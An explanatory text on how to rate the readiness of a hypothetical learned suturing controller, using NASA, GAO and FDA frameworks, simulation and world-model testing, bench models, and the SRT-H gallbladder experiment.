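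A strict rater would also question the arm's level of 9. Under NASA's rule for proven systems, a change of architecture or environment lowers the level to 5, at least initially. If analysis then shows that the new use is close to the old one, the level may be 6 or 7. This arm has always followed a surgeon's hand, and a learned controller may send it rapid small corrections that no surgeon would make. The 9 therefore applies only to the arm as a teleoperated product. Under the new controller, the arm might be at 5, or at 7 if the maker has confirmed that the commands stay within the speeds and forces of ordinary surgery. The system is at 4 either way, but the arm could limit the system's level once the other parts reach 6.

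Other people then repeat the rating. Berkeley Lab's *Technology Readiness Assessment* leaves the decision to a review team from outside the project and sets minimum levels for each approval point of a major project. NASA wants experienced raters with varied backgrounds, who need not be specialists in the technology but must know how people use it. For the suturing robot, this suggests a team made up of a surgeon from another hospital, a robotics engineer, and someone who can check which data went into the model.

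In the Chinese procedure, an expert panel reads the self-assessment, inspects the equipment or checks samples of the evidence as needed, questions the team and agrees on a verdict. The panel can find that the technology has reached the level, "basically" reached it, or not reached it. The middle verdict is hard to reconcile with the rule that a robot must meet every condition, and the standard does not define "basically". Readers who see "basically reached level 7" would therefore need to ask which condition is missing.

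The final step is to record what would raise the level. GAO calls this document a technology maturation plan, and NASA adds a separate assessment of how difficult each advance will be. Both are necessary because a system's level is that of its lowest part, which doesn't show how much work remains. In the example, two parts are at level 4, so a year spent on the controller alone would leave the system at level 4. A funder who saw only that level couldn't distinguish this system from one in which only the pedal was behind.

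### When the model or its use changes

In July the hypothetical team adds 300 recordings and retrains the controller to produce version 1.5. The level 4 rating was based on bench tests of version 1.4. The proof of concept still counts because the design is the same, so a cautious rater would put version 1.5 at level 3 until it passes the bench tests too. Repeating the tests might take only a few days if the team has kept the rig and the pass marks.

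More training is a reason to demote a model because, as Lavin and colleagues point out, engineers often cannot make an isolated change to a machine-learning system as they would in other software. New training examples can alter the model's behaviour everywhere, including on stitches that the old version placed well. If the team retrains the tracking model instead, the controller's tests also go out of date, since the unchanged controller now receives different input.

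Once the controller was on the market, each retrained version would return to level 7 or earlier under the switchback rule of Lavin and colleagues. The section on the United States discusses whether a maker may legally release the new version without a new authorisation.

If the team widens the intended use, the wider claim needs its own rating. Suppose the team wants to include patients with Crohn's disease, whose bowel can be thick, inflamed and fragile. Version 1.4 has not changed, so it stays at level 4 for the original claim. But the tracking model has never been trained or tested on inflamed bowel and the controller has never sewn it, so both might start at level 2 or 3 for these patients, as might the whole system. The team should report the two ratings side by side.

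If the controller were already on the market, NASA's rule for proven systems would rate it too high for the new patients. The rule would let a level 9 product start at level 5, which requires tests in a relevant environment, but nobody would have tested the controller on inflamed bowel. The rule suits a valve or a fuel cell because engineers can often calculate how a new environment will affect it. A learned model may fail on unfamiliar tissue in ways that no calculation predicts, so its level for the new use should be based on tests in that tissue.

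A rating can also go out of date when neither the model nor its use has changed. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a treatment in which implanted electrodes stimulate the brain. Models that recognised sleep from the brain's electrical signals fell from 92% to 76% accuracy from one night to another. Signals also shift over months as the disease progresses and tissue reacts to the electrode. A bowel controller is less exposed to such changes because it works for less than an hour on each patient, but its operating conditions can still change when hospitals replace lamps, cameras or brands of suture. GAO regards frequent self-assessments between the formal ones as good practice, and these would be a good time to check for such changes.

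### How well raters agree

In Barati and colleagues' review of software for judging surgeons' skill, two reviewers independently assigned a level to each of the 92 studies and agreed on 62 (67.4%). Most of the 30 disagreements were between levels 3 and 4, where the reviewers differed on whether a laboratory test with human participants validates the components (level 4) or is still a proof of concept (level 3).

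They settled all 30 by discussion, which made their rules explicit. They assigned level 3 to studies that tested a model only on a benchmark or another existing dataset, and level 4 to studies that brought hardware, software and participants together in a laboratory. A third person can apply these rules by reading a paper's methods section, which is much easier than deciding whether something is "validated".

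The reviewers agreed on two studies in three, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most of the studies ended up at one level and two raters who both favour that level will often agree by luck. If each reviewer had spread the ratings as in the final result, chance would have produced agreement on about 64% of the studies, or 59 of the 92. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. With ratings spread that way, kappa would be about 0.1. If both reviewers had instead divided their first ratings evenly between levels 3 and 4, it would be about 0.35. The true value depends on the actual first ratings, but both figures are low for a judgement that might decide a grant.

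The tie-breaking rules also made the ratings differ from the written definitions. In Barati and colleagues' adapted scale, level 5 covers models tested on clinical data or on data from another institution. They counted 26 studies with a clinical test environment and 14 that tested a model on data from another site, yet only two studies reached level 5 or above. The rule about existing datasets probably explains this, because many of the clinical studies analysed recorded operations. The result is defensible, but someone reading only the definitions would expect a very different distribution. Reviewers should therefore publish their tie-breaking rules along with the scale.

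Barati and colleagues added the readiness ratings during revision, in response to peer review, and call their adaptation a pragmatic approximation. Souei and colleagues used a stricter system. Two reviewers rated every study independently, counted only what the paper explicitly reported, and chose the lower level when they were unsure between two adjacent ones. A senior reviewer decided any cases they could not settle by discussion. The team also published its full scoring guide, with examples and the reasons for individual decisions.

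*Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* relied on consensus alone. The team drafted each rating from the cited evidence and revised it until no one objected. They report no agreement statistic because they did not test agreement, but they publish the evidence for every score so that others can check it. Consensus is quick and may be the only practical method for a small project. However, a junior colleague's doubts can be lost in the discussion, whereas two separate score sheets would have recorded them.

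A maker can copy the better parts of these methods with little effort. Two people rate the suturing robot before discussing it with each other, and the report includes both sets of levels and the final one. If one rater gives the takeover interface a 3 and the other a 5, the difference is useful because it probably means the test report is unclear.

### What reviews of published studies have found

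Reviewers have used readiness levels to judge whole fields, and the results have mostly been disappointing. Of the 92 studies that Barati and colleagues rated, 71 were at level 3, 19 at level 4, one at level 5 and one at level 7. More than half of the systems (53) analysed the data only after the task was over, and 35 had no external validation. Software like this might one day warn the suturing controller's supervisor that a stitch is going badly, but it would first have to work during the operation.

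Robots that steer catheters through blood vessels are closer to the suturing controller. Robertshaw, Karstensen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions*, found 14 studies in which AI moved the catheter or its guidewire. None involved a patient, and the reviewers placed the field at level 3. Their search ended in January 2023, so the rating is not current.

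The review also shows that a single readiness level for a field conveys little. The studies ranged from simulations to an experiment in which a controller used X-ray images to steer a guidewire in a removed pig liver. The liver experiment was arguably beyond readiness level 3. Half of the studies were at autonomy level 3 on the scale of Yang and colleagues, which is easily confused with readiness level 3. The review's basic counts also need checking, because the abstract gives ten studies on phantoms and four in simulation, while the review's own list shows eleven on phantoms, two in simulation and the one on the pig liver.

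The review by Souei and colleagues is the largest of the three, with 239 studies from 2000 to 2025. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and researchers have applied AI to choosing patients, placing the electrodes and setting the current. In adaptive stimulation, the device adjusts the current in response to the patient's signals, which makes it the closest equivalent to a learned controller, although it does not move an instrument.

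The scoring guide follows the machine-learning scale of Lavin and colleagues but adds clinical milestones. Level 3 is a test in simulated or controlled conditions, and level 4 is a model trained and tested on existing patient data. Level 5 requires some sign that the system can run outside the research computer, such as a prototype for clinicians or a silent run alongside normal care. Level 6 requires new data collected under a stated protocol, with clinicians involved or the constraints of their workflow taken into account. Level 7 is pilot use, level 8 is routine use in one centre or one vendor's products, and level 9 is regulatory clearance or adoption by several centres.

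On this scale, 86.2% of the studies were at levels 2 to 4, with 65.7% at level 4. The other 13.8% were at levels 5 and 6. Souei and colleagues attribute the low levels more to limited validation than to weak algorithms. Only 14 studies tested a model on patients from another institution, and only six papers dealt with how to freeze, version or retrain a model in use.

Studies of adaptive stimulation reached comparatively high levels, with 14 of 73 at level 5 or 6. But only two of the 73 had external validation, a much smaller share than among studies on programming the device (4 of 27). A team can reach level 5 or 6 by working closely with clinicians in one hospital, so the level does not show whether the system would work in another.

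These levels are not comparable with those for surgical skill assessment, because Souei and colleagues assigned level 4 to models tested on existing patient data, whereas Barati and colleagues kept such models at level 3.

Ratings based on papers are probably also too low. Souei and colleagues note that they may have missed later clinical trials whose reports barely mention the AI, and companies often have test results they never publish. Reviews of this kind are good evidence of what a field has demonstrated in public, but not of the readiness of a particular product, whose maker should be able to show its own files.

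### Objections to readiness levels

Levels are ranks, so adding or averaging them gives meaningless results. The parts of the suturing robot are at levels 9, 9, 5, 4 and 4, which average 6.2. Level 6 would mean that a representative prototype had worked in a relevant environment, and no one has tried that. If the team also listed the lights and the operating table, both at level 9, the average would rise to 7 without any change to the robot. The lowest level, the median and the share of studies at each level can all be used because they depend only on order.

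The lowest-part rule avoids averaging the levels, but it works only if the list of parts is complete. If a team leaves out the takeover interface and the controller reaches level 5, the team can report a 5 even if nobody can safely stop the robot. The independent raters should therefore check the list before they look at the levels.

Critics also point out that a level does not measure benefit or the size of a risk. GAO states that its assessments do not measure risk either. They identify specific gaps, such as missing performance data, which a formal risk analysis can then quantify. In the example, the controller and the takeover interface are both at level 4. If the controller misplaces a stitch, the surgeon removes it and loses a few minutes, but if the takeover fails, the needle keeps moving inside the bowel. The takeover interface therefore deserves attention first, even though both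 parts need the same amount of progress on the scale.

A controller could reach level 9 without offering any benefit over hand sewing, if its joins leak as often and take longer to make. Souei and colleagues describe their levels as independent of scientific quality, and a level 3 study may teach the field more than a level 6 one. The review of Chinese medicine tried to account for benefit and quality by also considering whether a technology had beaten methods without AI and whether others had replicated the result. This makes its levels more informative but harder to compare with those in other studies. It seems better to keep the level as it is and report the comparison with surgeons separately.

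Assigning a level is also difficult because readiness depends on how general the claimed task is. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo made this argument for AI as a whole in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021), where they plotted readiness against generality. A technology can be near the top of the scale for a narrow task and near the bottom for a broad one. The suturing controller is at level 4 for suturing along a marked line in healthy small bowel. With the same code and test results, it is perhaps at level 2 for "suturing soft tissue", which would include arteries, bladder and skin.

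Fixing the claim in advance answers this objection for a single product, but it does not help much when reviewers compare many studies whose tasks differ in breadth. It also lets a team choose the narrowest claim that qualifies for the level it wants. A level 7 rating that covers only one surgeon, one camera and one breed of pig can be accurate but of little use to a hospital, so the reader has to judge the claim as well as the level.

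Teams have reasons to want a high level. Project approval can depend on it, as in China's national research programme and at Berkeley Lab. Lavin and colleagues recommend that organisations set performance targets for reaching certain levels within a given period. That may motivate engineers, but the people who supply the evidence then miss their own target if it falls short. GAO found that costs grew and schedules slipped in many programmes because of overly optimistic assumptions about how a technology would mature.

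Independent raters reduce this bias but do not remove it, because they mostly read documents the team wrote. A team can mislead them without falsifying anything, for example by reporting the 20 joins that went well and describing six earlier failures as "set-up runs". The panel for the suturing robot should therefore ask for the log of every run since version 1.4 was frozen, choose several runs at random, and watch the unedited video of each.

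## What computer simulation can establish

In the invented example, the suturing controller reached level 4 on still pieces of pig bowel, and its next test is on bowel that moves and bleeds. Such bench tests are slow, while a simulator can repeat the same stitch thousands of times overnight. Developers use simulation to train a controller, to find its faults quickly, and to supply evidence for a decision, such as whether to go on to live animals. For training and fault-finding, a flawed simulator mostly wastes time, because later physical tests can expose its errors. But a simulation used as evidence may replace some of those tests, so the team must first show that the simulation's results can be trusted.

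### Training and screening

In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. A scripted program with access to the retractor's exact position produced 1,500 demonstrations, and the controller learned from those alone. *Cosmos-H-Surgical* (2025) describes another source of training data, in which a video model generates clips of surgery and a second model estimates the robot movements that would have produced them. Yee and colleagues cite a project in which controllers trained in simulation retracted tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips in a live animal.

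Yee's team screened the 31 candidate designs for the rabbit operation in its own simulator, giving each design 16 runs of 15 seconds. A run counted as a failure if the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point in the abdominal wall. The designs that best reproduced the surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe once they controlled the arms, which a comparison with stored recordings would have missed. The share of simulated runs that lifted the appendix fell from 81% to 19% when the team did not correct for delays in the sensor recordings.

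The team gave its simulated organs typical stiffness values instead of fitting them to the actual specimen. This was acceptable because the team used the simulator only to compare designs. The simulator could not have shown how hard the instruments would pull on a particular rabbit's appendix.

### Assessing credibility step by step

*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to justify a simulation used as evidence for a medical device. It extends V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title defines credibility as trust in a model's ability to predict, based on all available evidence. The guidance sets out nine steps: three to define the model's purpose, three to plan the evidence, and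 three to gather, judge and report it.

The first step is to state a narrow question about the real world. For the suturing controller, the question might be, "When healthy small bowel moves with breathing, does version 1.4 keep the pull on each stitch below the force that tears the bowel wall?" "Is the device safe?" would be too broad.

The second step is to state the context of use: what the team simulates, how it will use the output, and which bench, animal or clinical data will also help answer the question. The third is to rate the model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence depends only on the question, so a better simulator does not reduce it. The table shows how one simulator can have very different model risks.

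| Use of the suturing simulator (invented) | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which breathing patterns to try first on removed bowel | High, since nothing else guides the choice | Low: wasted bench time | Low to medium |
| Support a move to live pigs, alongside bench tests | Medium | Medium: an injured animal and a delayed project | Medium |
| Replace further physical tests before the first patient | High | High: a torn bowel | High |

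The team then plans its evidence. Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is. For example, the team can rerun the simulation with the bowel divided into smaller elements and with shorter time steps. If the pull on the stitch changes noticeably, the first result depended partly on the element size or time step.

Validation compares the simulation with real measurements that were not used to build it. Adjusting the simulated stiffness until it matches ten pieces of pig bowel is calibration, and a good match to those same ten pieces proves little. To validate the simulation, the team has to predict the pull in other pieces and then measure it. The higher the model risk, the more rigorous the validation should be, for instance by testing a statistically meaningful number of samples instead of one or two. FDA recommends that makers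 justify the validation plan and discuss it with the agency before they carry it out.

The results also need a margin for uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, the simulated pull peaks at 1.5 newtons and healthy bowel tears at 2.0. The simulator was wrong by up to 0.3 newtons in validation, and changing the stiffness within its plausible range raises the peak by up to 0.4. Together, these could bring the pull to 2.2 newtons, so the simulation does not show that the pull stays below the tearing limit, even though its best estimate is well below it.

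The last steps are to gather the evidence, judge whether it is adequate for the stated use, and write a report. Neither V&V 40 nor the guidance sets a credibility score that a model must reach. An FDA reviewer, answering a question at the webinar, said that simulation alone could in theory support approval of a device in the highest risk class, but that it would be "a hard road to travel" because the influence and the consequence would both be near their maximum.

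FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes pure machine learning, so it applies to the physics of the simulated bowel but not to the learned controller. For mixtures of the two, FDA advises makers to assess the parts separately as far as possible and to consult the agency early. Separate assessment is not enough, because a simulator can predict forces accurately and still produce unrealistic images. The controller chooses its movements from those images, so the team also has to validate the simulator and controller running together.

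### Why success in simulation may not carry over

Soft tissue is difficult to model. A needle pushes the bowel wall inward before it breaks through, and the distance depends on the stiffness of several layers and on how firmly the other instrument holds the edge. If the simulated wall gives way too early, the controller may learn not to push far enough for real bowel. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that even advanced simulators that support cutting and suturing lack realistic models of tissue made of several materials.

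Simulated images also differ from real ones. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, report that conventional simulators poorly reproduce effects such as bleeding, smoke from electrosurgery and reflections on wet surfaces. A drop of blood may hide the edge that the tracking model follows, and a reflection may look like the needle.

Real equipment also changes with use, while simulated instruments don't wear out unless someone programs them to. In long-term tests for *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that wear altered how the cable-driven instruments moved, and they had to replace cameras with slightly different ones. One established controller then performed below its originally published results. Simulations also often omit delay. If the simulated arm responds at once but the real one responds a tenth of a second later, the controller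 corrects for a position that the needle has already left.

These errors compound. A stitch that lands two millimetres off leaves the bowel in a shape that the training data may not include, which makes the next movement less reliable, so a controller that does well on single stitches can still fail over a line of 20.

### Remedies and measured results

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers vary the simulator's settings at random during training. Training then covers stiff and soft bowel, bright and dim light, and short and long delays, so real conditions are more likely to fall within its range. This works only for differences that the developers thought to vary, so randomising tissue stiffness does not prepare the controller for blood if the simulator contains none.

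Wang and colleagues instead removed from the images what they could not simulate well. Software finds the retractor in each image and blanks out everything else, so the controller receives no information about the drapes, the lighting or the rest of the room. They also added 1,000 demonstrations of recovering from a wrong position, smoothed the arm's path, and corrupted the training images to imitate sensor faults.

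They then measured how much each remedy mattered. Two surgeons defined 50 retractor positions on an artificial abdomen, and the team recreated them for every version of the controller. A retractor counted as "grasped" if it stayed in the gripper after the surgeon let go, and as "held" only if the wound also stayed open as the surgeon had set it. The table shows results for five of the eight versions in the main comparison.

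| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped by the real robot | Held by the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without simulated loss of camera input | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| Without recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Without path smoothing | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without blanking out the background | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The full system transferred well, but simulation was a poor guide to which version would work best on the real robot. The version without blanking ranked third of eight in simulation and last on the real robot, while the version without recovery demonstrations ranked last in simulation and third on the real robot. Across all eight versions, the correlation between simulated and real grasp rates works out at only about 0.3. The background probably caused little trouble in simulation because the simulated scenes closely resembled the training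 scenes. A team that chose designs by simulated success alone might have dropped blanking as unnecessary.

The simulator also had no deformable tissue, so it recorded how far the retractor moved and could not measure whether the wound stayed open. The headline comparison of 94% with 90% therefore leaves out the result that matters most to the surgeon, which was 78%.

Few other studies offer such pairs of results, and Shahid and colleagues found only seven among their 220 studies. In those seven, success rates ranged from 50 percentage points higher in simulation to 10 points higher on the real robot. One of the best results since then comes from ultrasound. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026), a simulator-trained controller steered the probe to the required view in 390 of 400 real runs without further training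 on the robot. Ultrasound is probably easier than suturing because the probe does not pierce or cut anything, and the simulator mainly has to produce accurate images.

Fine-tuning on real data is the other main remedy. Nelson and colleagues adapted a controller already trained on about 600 hours of surgical recordings to suture an artificial pad. Its success rate on the individual steps was roughly 47% with about two hours of demonstrations of the task and 73% with about six hours. However, the data must come from the right setting, and the cadaver recordings in the rabbit study did not.

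### Learned video models as test tools

Since 2025, several groups have replaced a simulator's equations with a learned video model, often called a world model. It takes an image and a series of robot movements and generates the video frames that should follow. The model learns from recordings how tissue moves, so nobody has to specify the tissue's stiffness. Its images also look much more like real surgery than those of an equation-based simulator.

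Zbinden and colleagues tested whether such a model could predict how well a controller would perform on a real robot. They adapted Cosmos, a general video model from NVIDIA, to the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci. Each test starts from the first camera image of a real run. The controller chooses its movements, the video model generates the next 12 frames, and the controller continues from the last frame. People or a trained classifier then judge from the video whether the task succeeded.

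The team compared three controller designs, each with half and with full training, making six controllers. Each controller attempted four tasks on a suture pad, ten times per task on the real robot and ten times in the video model from the same starting images. The correlation between real and predicted success rates was 0.72 when people judged the videos and 0.76 when the classifier did. These correlations are high enough to help choose which controllers to test on the robot, but they leave over 40% of the variation in real success rates unexplained.

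The video model also overestimated the success rate, by 14 to 15 percentage points on average. In some videos, a needle "snapped" into a gripper that had missed it. The opposite error, a well-held needle falling out, was less common. Training the model only on successful recordings raised the overestimate to 32.5 points. A model trained on few examples of dropped needles tends to generate a successful grasp whatever the robot does.

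In a small test on pig gallbladders outside the body, one controller succeeded in eight of nine runs in the video model and seven of nine on the robot. With only one controller and so few runs, the test provides little evidence about whether the video model can be used to distinguish good controllers from bad ones on tissue.

The 2026 successor of Gamazo Tejero and colleagues runs in real time, so a surgeon can also operate inside the generated video from a console. However, the added speed weakened the correlation with the real robot.

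| Task | Zbinden and colleagues, scored by classifier | Gamazo Tejero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the needle | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Handing it to the other gripper | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Passing it through the pad | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Tying the knot | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| All four together | 0.76 | 0.70 |

A negative correlation means that controllers that did better in the video tended to do worse on the robot. The faster model sometimes invented the shape of the thread where it crossed over itself, and such crossings are hard to avoid in a knot. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that the faster model cannot yet replace the slower kind for fine two-handed work. The faster model underestimated success by 12 points on average, so a team cannot apply a standard correction to every video model.

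The correlation across all tasks does not show these failures. It can be high because some tasks are easier than others in both settings, which does not help in choosing between controllers. The correlations for single tasks are also uncertain because each is based on only six controllers. With that number, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none in the table does.

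Video models of everyday robot tasks have done better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six controllers over 540 runs. But that model was given the movements each controller had produced and only predicted their outcome. In the surgical tests, the controller reacted to the generated images, so an early mistake in the video could change everything after it.

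False success also occurs outside surgery. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps, and the error was largest for controllers that seldom succeeded. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced this error with recordings that start from the same situation as a success but end in a verified failure because the robot moved differently. On a real arm, the share of failures that the model predicted as near-successes fell from 90% to 33%, which is still too high for a safety test.

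*WorldFailBench* (2026) adds that a model can predict the right success rate but get the type, timing or conditions of the failures wrong. In one example, the model kept predicting success after someone had moved a basket and the controller had begun to fail. If the suturing controller fails in 5% of stitches, the surgeon needs to know whether it drops the needle or tears the bowel.

Better-looking video does not show that a simulation is accurate either. Nelson and colleagues built a video model for nine kinds of robot and compared its frames with real recordings. The frames matched less closely for tissue than for bench scenes, and the team describes the evaluation of surgical video models as an open problem. FDA's guidance on simulation also does not cover such models. The agency has drafted a framework for AI models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support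 Regulatory Decision-Making*, but it is for drugs and biological products. A device maker can still voluntarily apply the nine steps in the simulation guidance to a video model, but the model has no equations to verify, so nearly all the evidence has to come from validation.

### The readiness level and the evidence behind it

On most of the scales compared earlier, simulation alone supports level 2 or 3. Mankins's example of a flight-control algorithm with simulated inputs might justify level 4 if the controller ran on the robot's own computer. That seems too high for a suturing robot, because no needle has yet touched any physical material. Using a more realistic simulator or running more simulations does not raise the level.

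Simulation can still contribute at higher readiness levels, alongside physical tests. If the suturing team has tested removed bowel moving at slow and fast breathing rates, a validated simulator can estimate the results at rates in between. It cannot extend the results to inflamed bowel, for which the team has no measurements. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) use simulation to measure how well a robot steers through blood vessels and leave clinical outcomes to tests in living subjects.

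A reviewer who receives simulation results as evidence should ask for:

- the exact question, and the other evidence that will help to answer it;
- paired runs of the same controller version from the same starting positions, in simulation and on the real equipment, with the outcome of each run;
- proof that the validation data played no part in building or adjusting the simulator;
- results for several controllers, including poor ones, because false successes are most common there;
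- the types of failure in both settings, counted separately for each task;
- the range of stiffness, lighting and delay that the team tried, with the worst result;
- a list of what the simulator leaves out, such as blood, smoke or tearing.

The reviewer can also ask the team to write down the simulator's predictions before the next bench test. For example, the simulator might predict that version 1.4 will misplace two stitches in 20 on moving bowel, and where those two will be. The bench test will then show within a day how far to trust the simulator.

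## Phantoms, removed tissue and cadavers, and how many runs are enough

In the invented example, the suturing controller has so far sewn only stationary pieces of pig bowel. Before testing it on something harder, its makers have to decide what the robot should sew, what to measure and how many runs to do. The choice of what to sew comes first, because a failure can't appear in a bench test if the model lacks the conditions that cause it.

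### Choosing a model by the failure it must reveal

| Bench model | What it reproduces | What it omits | A suturing failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid phantom | The shape and size of the anatomy | Any give in the tissue | An instrument cannot reach the stitch line |
| Soft phantom, such as a silicone pad | Contact, friction and some stretch, nearly the same in every copy | Tissue layers, wet surfaces, differences between patients | The gripper drops the needle, or the knot slips |
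| Removed bowel, lying still | Real layers and real tearing, with differences between animals | Blood flow, breathing, neighbouring organs | The thread cuts through the wall |
| Removed bowel on a moving stage, with pumped blood | The same, plus motion and a partly hidden edge | Clotting, swelling, healing | The tracking model loses the edge in the middle of a stitch |
| Cadaver | The whole anatomy and the way in through the abdominal wall | Circulation, breathing, the stiffness of living tissue | A fold of bowel blocks the camera |

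A less realistic model is sometimes the better choice. If the team wants to know whether version 1.4 drops the needle less often than version 1.3, silicone pads are best because both versions face the same task. With removed bowel, one version may get easier pieces. Tissue also wears out, so an edge that has been sewn once is no longer fresh for the next run.

The team has to name the failure first because a join can leak for different reasons, and bench tests can't detect all of them. If the team fills a finished join with coloured water and raises the pressure, a gap between two stitches shows at once. But a join can also leak after several days because tight stitches have cut off the blood supply to the edge. No bench model has a blood supply that keeps tissue alive, so bench runs can't test for that kind of leak, however many the team does.

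In their article on automating parts of operations, Nagy and Haidegger rank test tasks by clinical realism in five steps. The lowest step is training tasks on rigid phantoms, the second is surgical tasks on simple phantoms, and the third is surgical tasks on realistic phantoms with little or no soft-tissue contact. The fourth step covers tasks that deform soft tissue, and the fifth covers tasks that change how it is connected, such as cutting. The scale is useful for comparing papers, but a test's rank depends on the task as much as on the phantom or tissue used. Sewing a piece of removed bowel would probably reach the top step, even though the bowel neither bleeds nor moves.

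### Models and measures for robotic thrombectomy

The most detailed advice on bench models for AI-driven robots concerns thrombectomy, which treats a stroke by pulling a clot out of a brain artery. A doctor inserts a guidewire and a catheter at the groin or wrist and steers them up through the neck into the brain. Robertshaw and colleagues based their 2026 position statement on three rounds of anonymous questions to 22 engineers, doctors, patient representatives and other experts. An item passed if at least 80% of those with an opinion agreed with it.

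The panel divided the operation into phases and asked which test settings would be useful for developing a robot for each phase. It accepted simulation, phantoms, cadavers and live animals for steering to the neck, steering into the brain and removing the clot. It accepted only cadavers for withdrawing the equipment and closing the puncture.

In every setting, the panel wanted vessels to have a realistic shape, deform, and contain the fatty plaques of diseased arteries, and the robot to handle the guidewire and catheter together. It also endorsed simulated blood flow for every setting except live animals, which have their own blood flow, but did not endorse simulated breathing.

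Robertshaw and colleagues then relaxed these demands for early work, because a laboratory that has to build all of this first may never test its idea. They propose three levels of complexity:

- A simple model has realistic vessels that accept a real guidewire and catheter. A rigid, transparent phantom with a camera above it is enough, so the laboratory needs no X-ray machine.
- A standard model adds vessels that deform. Pig organs or a human placenta can serve instead of a flexible phantom.
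- A complex model adds blood flow, a pulse and disease. Human cadavers and live pigs belong here, and the cadavers have the more accurate anatomy.

Many ideas can be tested on simple models first, and only the best few need testing on complex ones. This approach would suit the bowel controller, which could be tested in a soft tube, then in removed bowel, and finally in bowel that is moving, bleeding or inflamed.

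Success rate was the only bench measure to get every vote for simulation, phantoms and cadavers. The panel also agreed, for all three, on the number of phases completed, failures such as entering the wrong branch, handling errors, procedure time and contact forces. Other measures passed only in some settings, such as X-ray time for simulation and cadavers, and path length for phantoms. The measures for live animals are clinical, such as restored blood flow, torn or perforated vessels and bleeding.

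From this list, Robertshaw and colleagues recommend that early projects report success rate, phases completed, failures, handling errors, path length and time. Researchers can add X-ray time and the speed of the instrument's tip as the technology matures. Robertshaw and colleagues are more cautious about two measures that the panel had approved, path-following error and force. Path-following error compares the catheter's route with the centre line of the vessel, which is not necessarily the best route. Nobody can yet measure forces in patients, so nobody knows which force is too high. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest comparing the robot's forces with those of an expert, but no suitable method exists. They want researchers to find out soon how forces on the bench relate to perforations and bleeding in living subjects.

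Until someone does, pressing gently on a phantom doesn't show that a catheter robot will press gently on tissue. The bowel team is in a better position because it can pull stitches through removed bowel until the wall tears, then set a limit well below that force.

The panel was small and mostly European, and only 11 or 12 members voted on each score for restored blood flow. The statement also defines success rate as successes "in a given number of evaluations" but lets each team choose that number.

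### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller on gallbladders removed from pigs. The controller completed its part of the operation on all eight test organs without anyone taking over.

That part was the second of three. Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the surgeon first separates the gallbladder from the liver, then clips and cuts the bile duct and the artery, and finally takes the organ out. The robot took 17 steps to place three clips on each of the two tubes and cut between them. Press reports described the experiment as more than this. ZME Science quotes Krieger calling it "really a full procedure", and Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* describes the organs as "a lifelike patient".

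The team recorded people operating the robot for about 17 hours on 34 specimens, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment. Annotators divided the recordings into about 16,000 short, labelled sequences. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) instead lists about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Some of these were recovery demonstrations, in which the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then corrected the error.

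The controller has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer processes the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next step in words (such as "place second clip on left tube"), whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction (such as "move right arm to the right"). The lower layer takes either the step or the correction, along with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments' wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions between the layers are in plain language, a supervisor can read them and overrule them by voice.

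The upper layer chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It picked the right one of 18 kinds of correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction probably did little harm in most cases, since the next one came three seconds later.

The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, ZME Science reports. In one video on the project page, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once before the upper layer redirects it to one. The score of eight out of eight does not reflect these corrections. They are the most useful part of the experiment for anyone planning a test in live animals, because a misplaced clip is hard to undo and a misplaced cut is worse.

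The comparison with a surgeon was small and involved only one expert. The team altered the instruments to make the clipping and cutting movements without clipping or cutting anything, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same specimens. The robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that someone could step in. Because neither the surgeon nor the robot changed the tissue, the test could compare only their movements, not the quality of the result.

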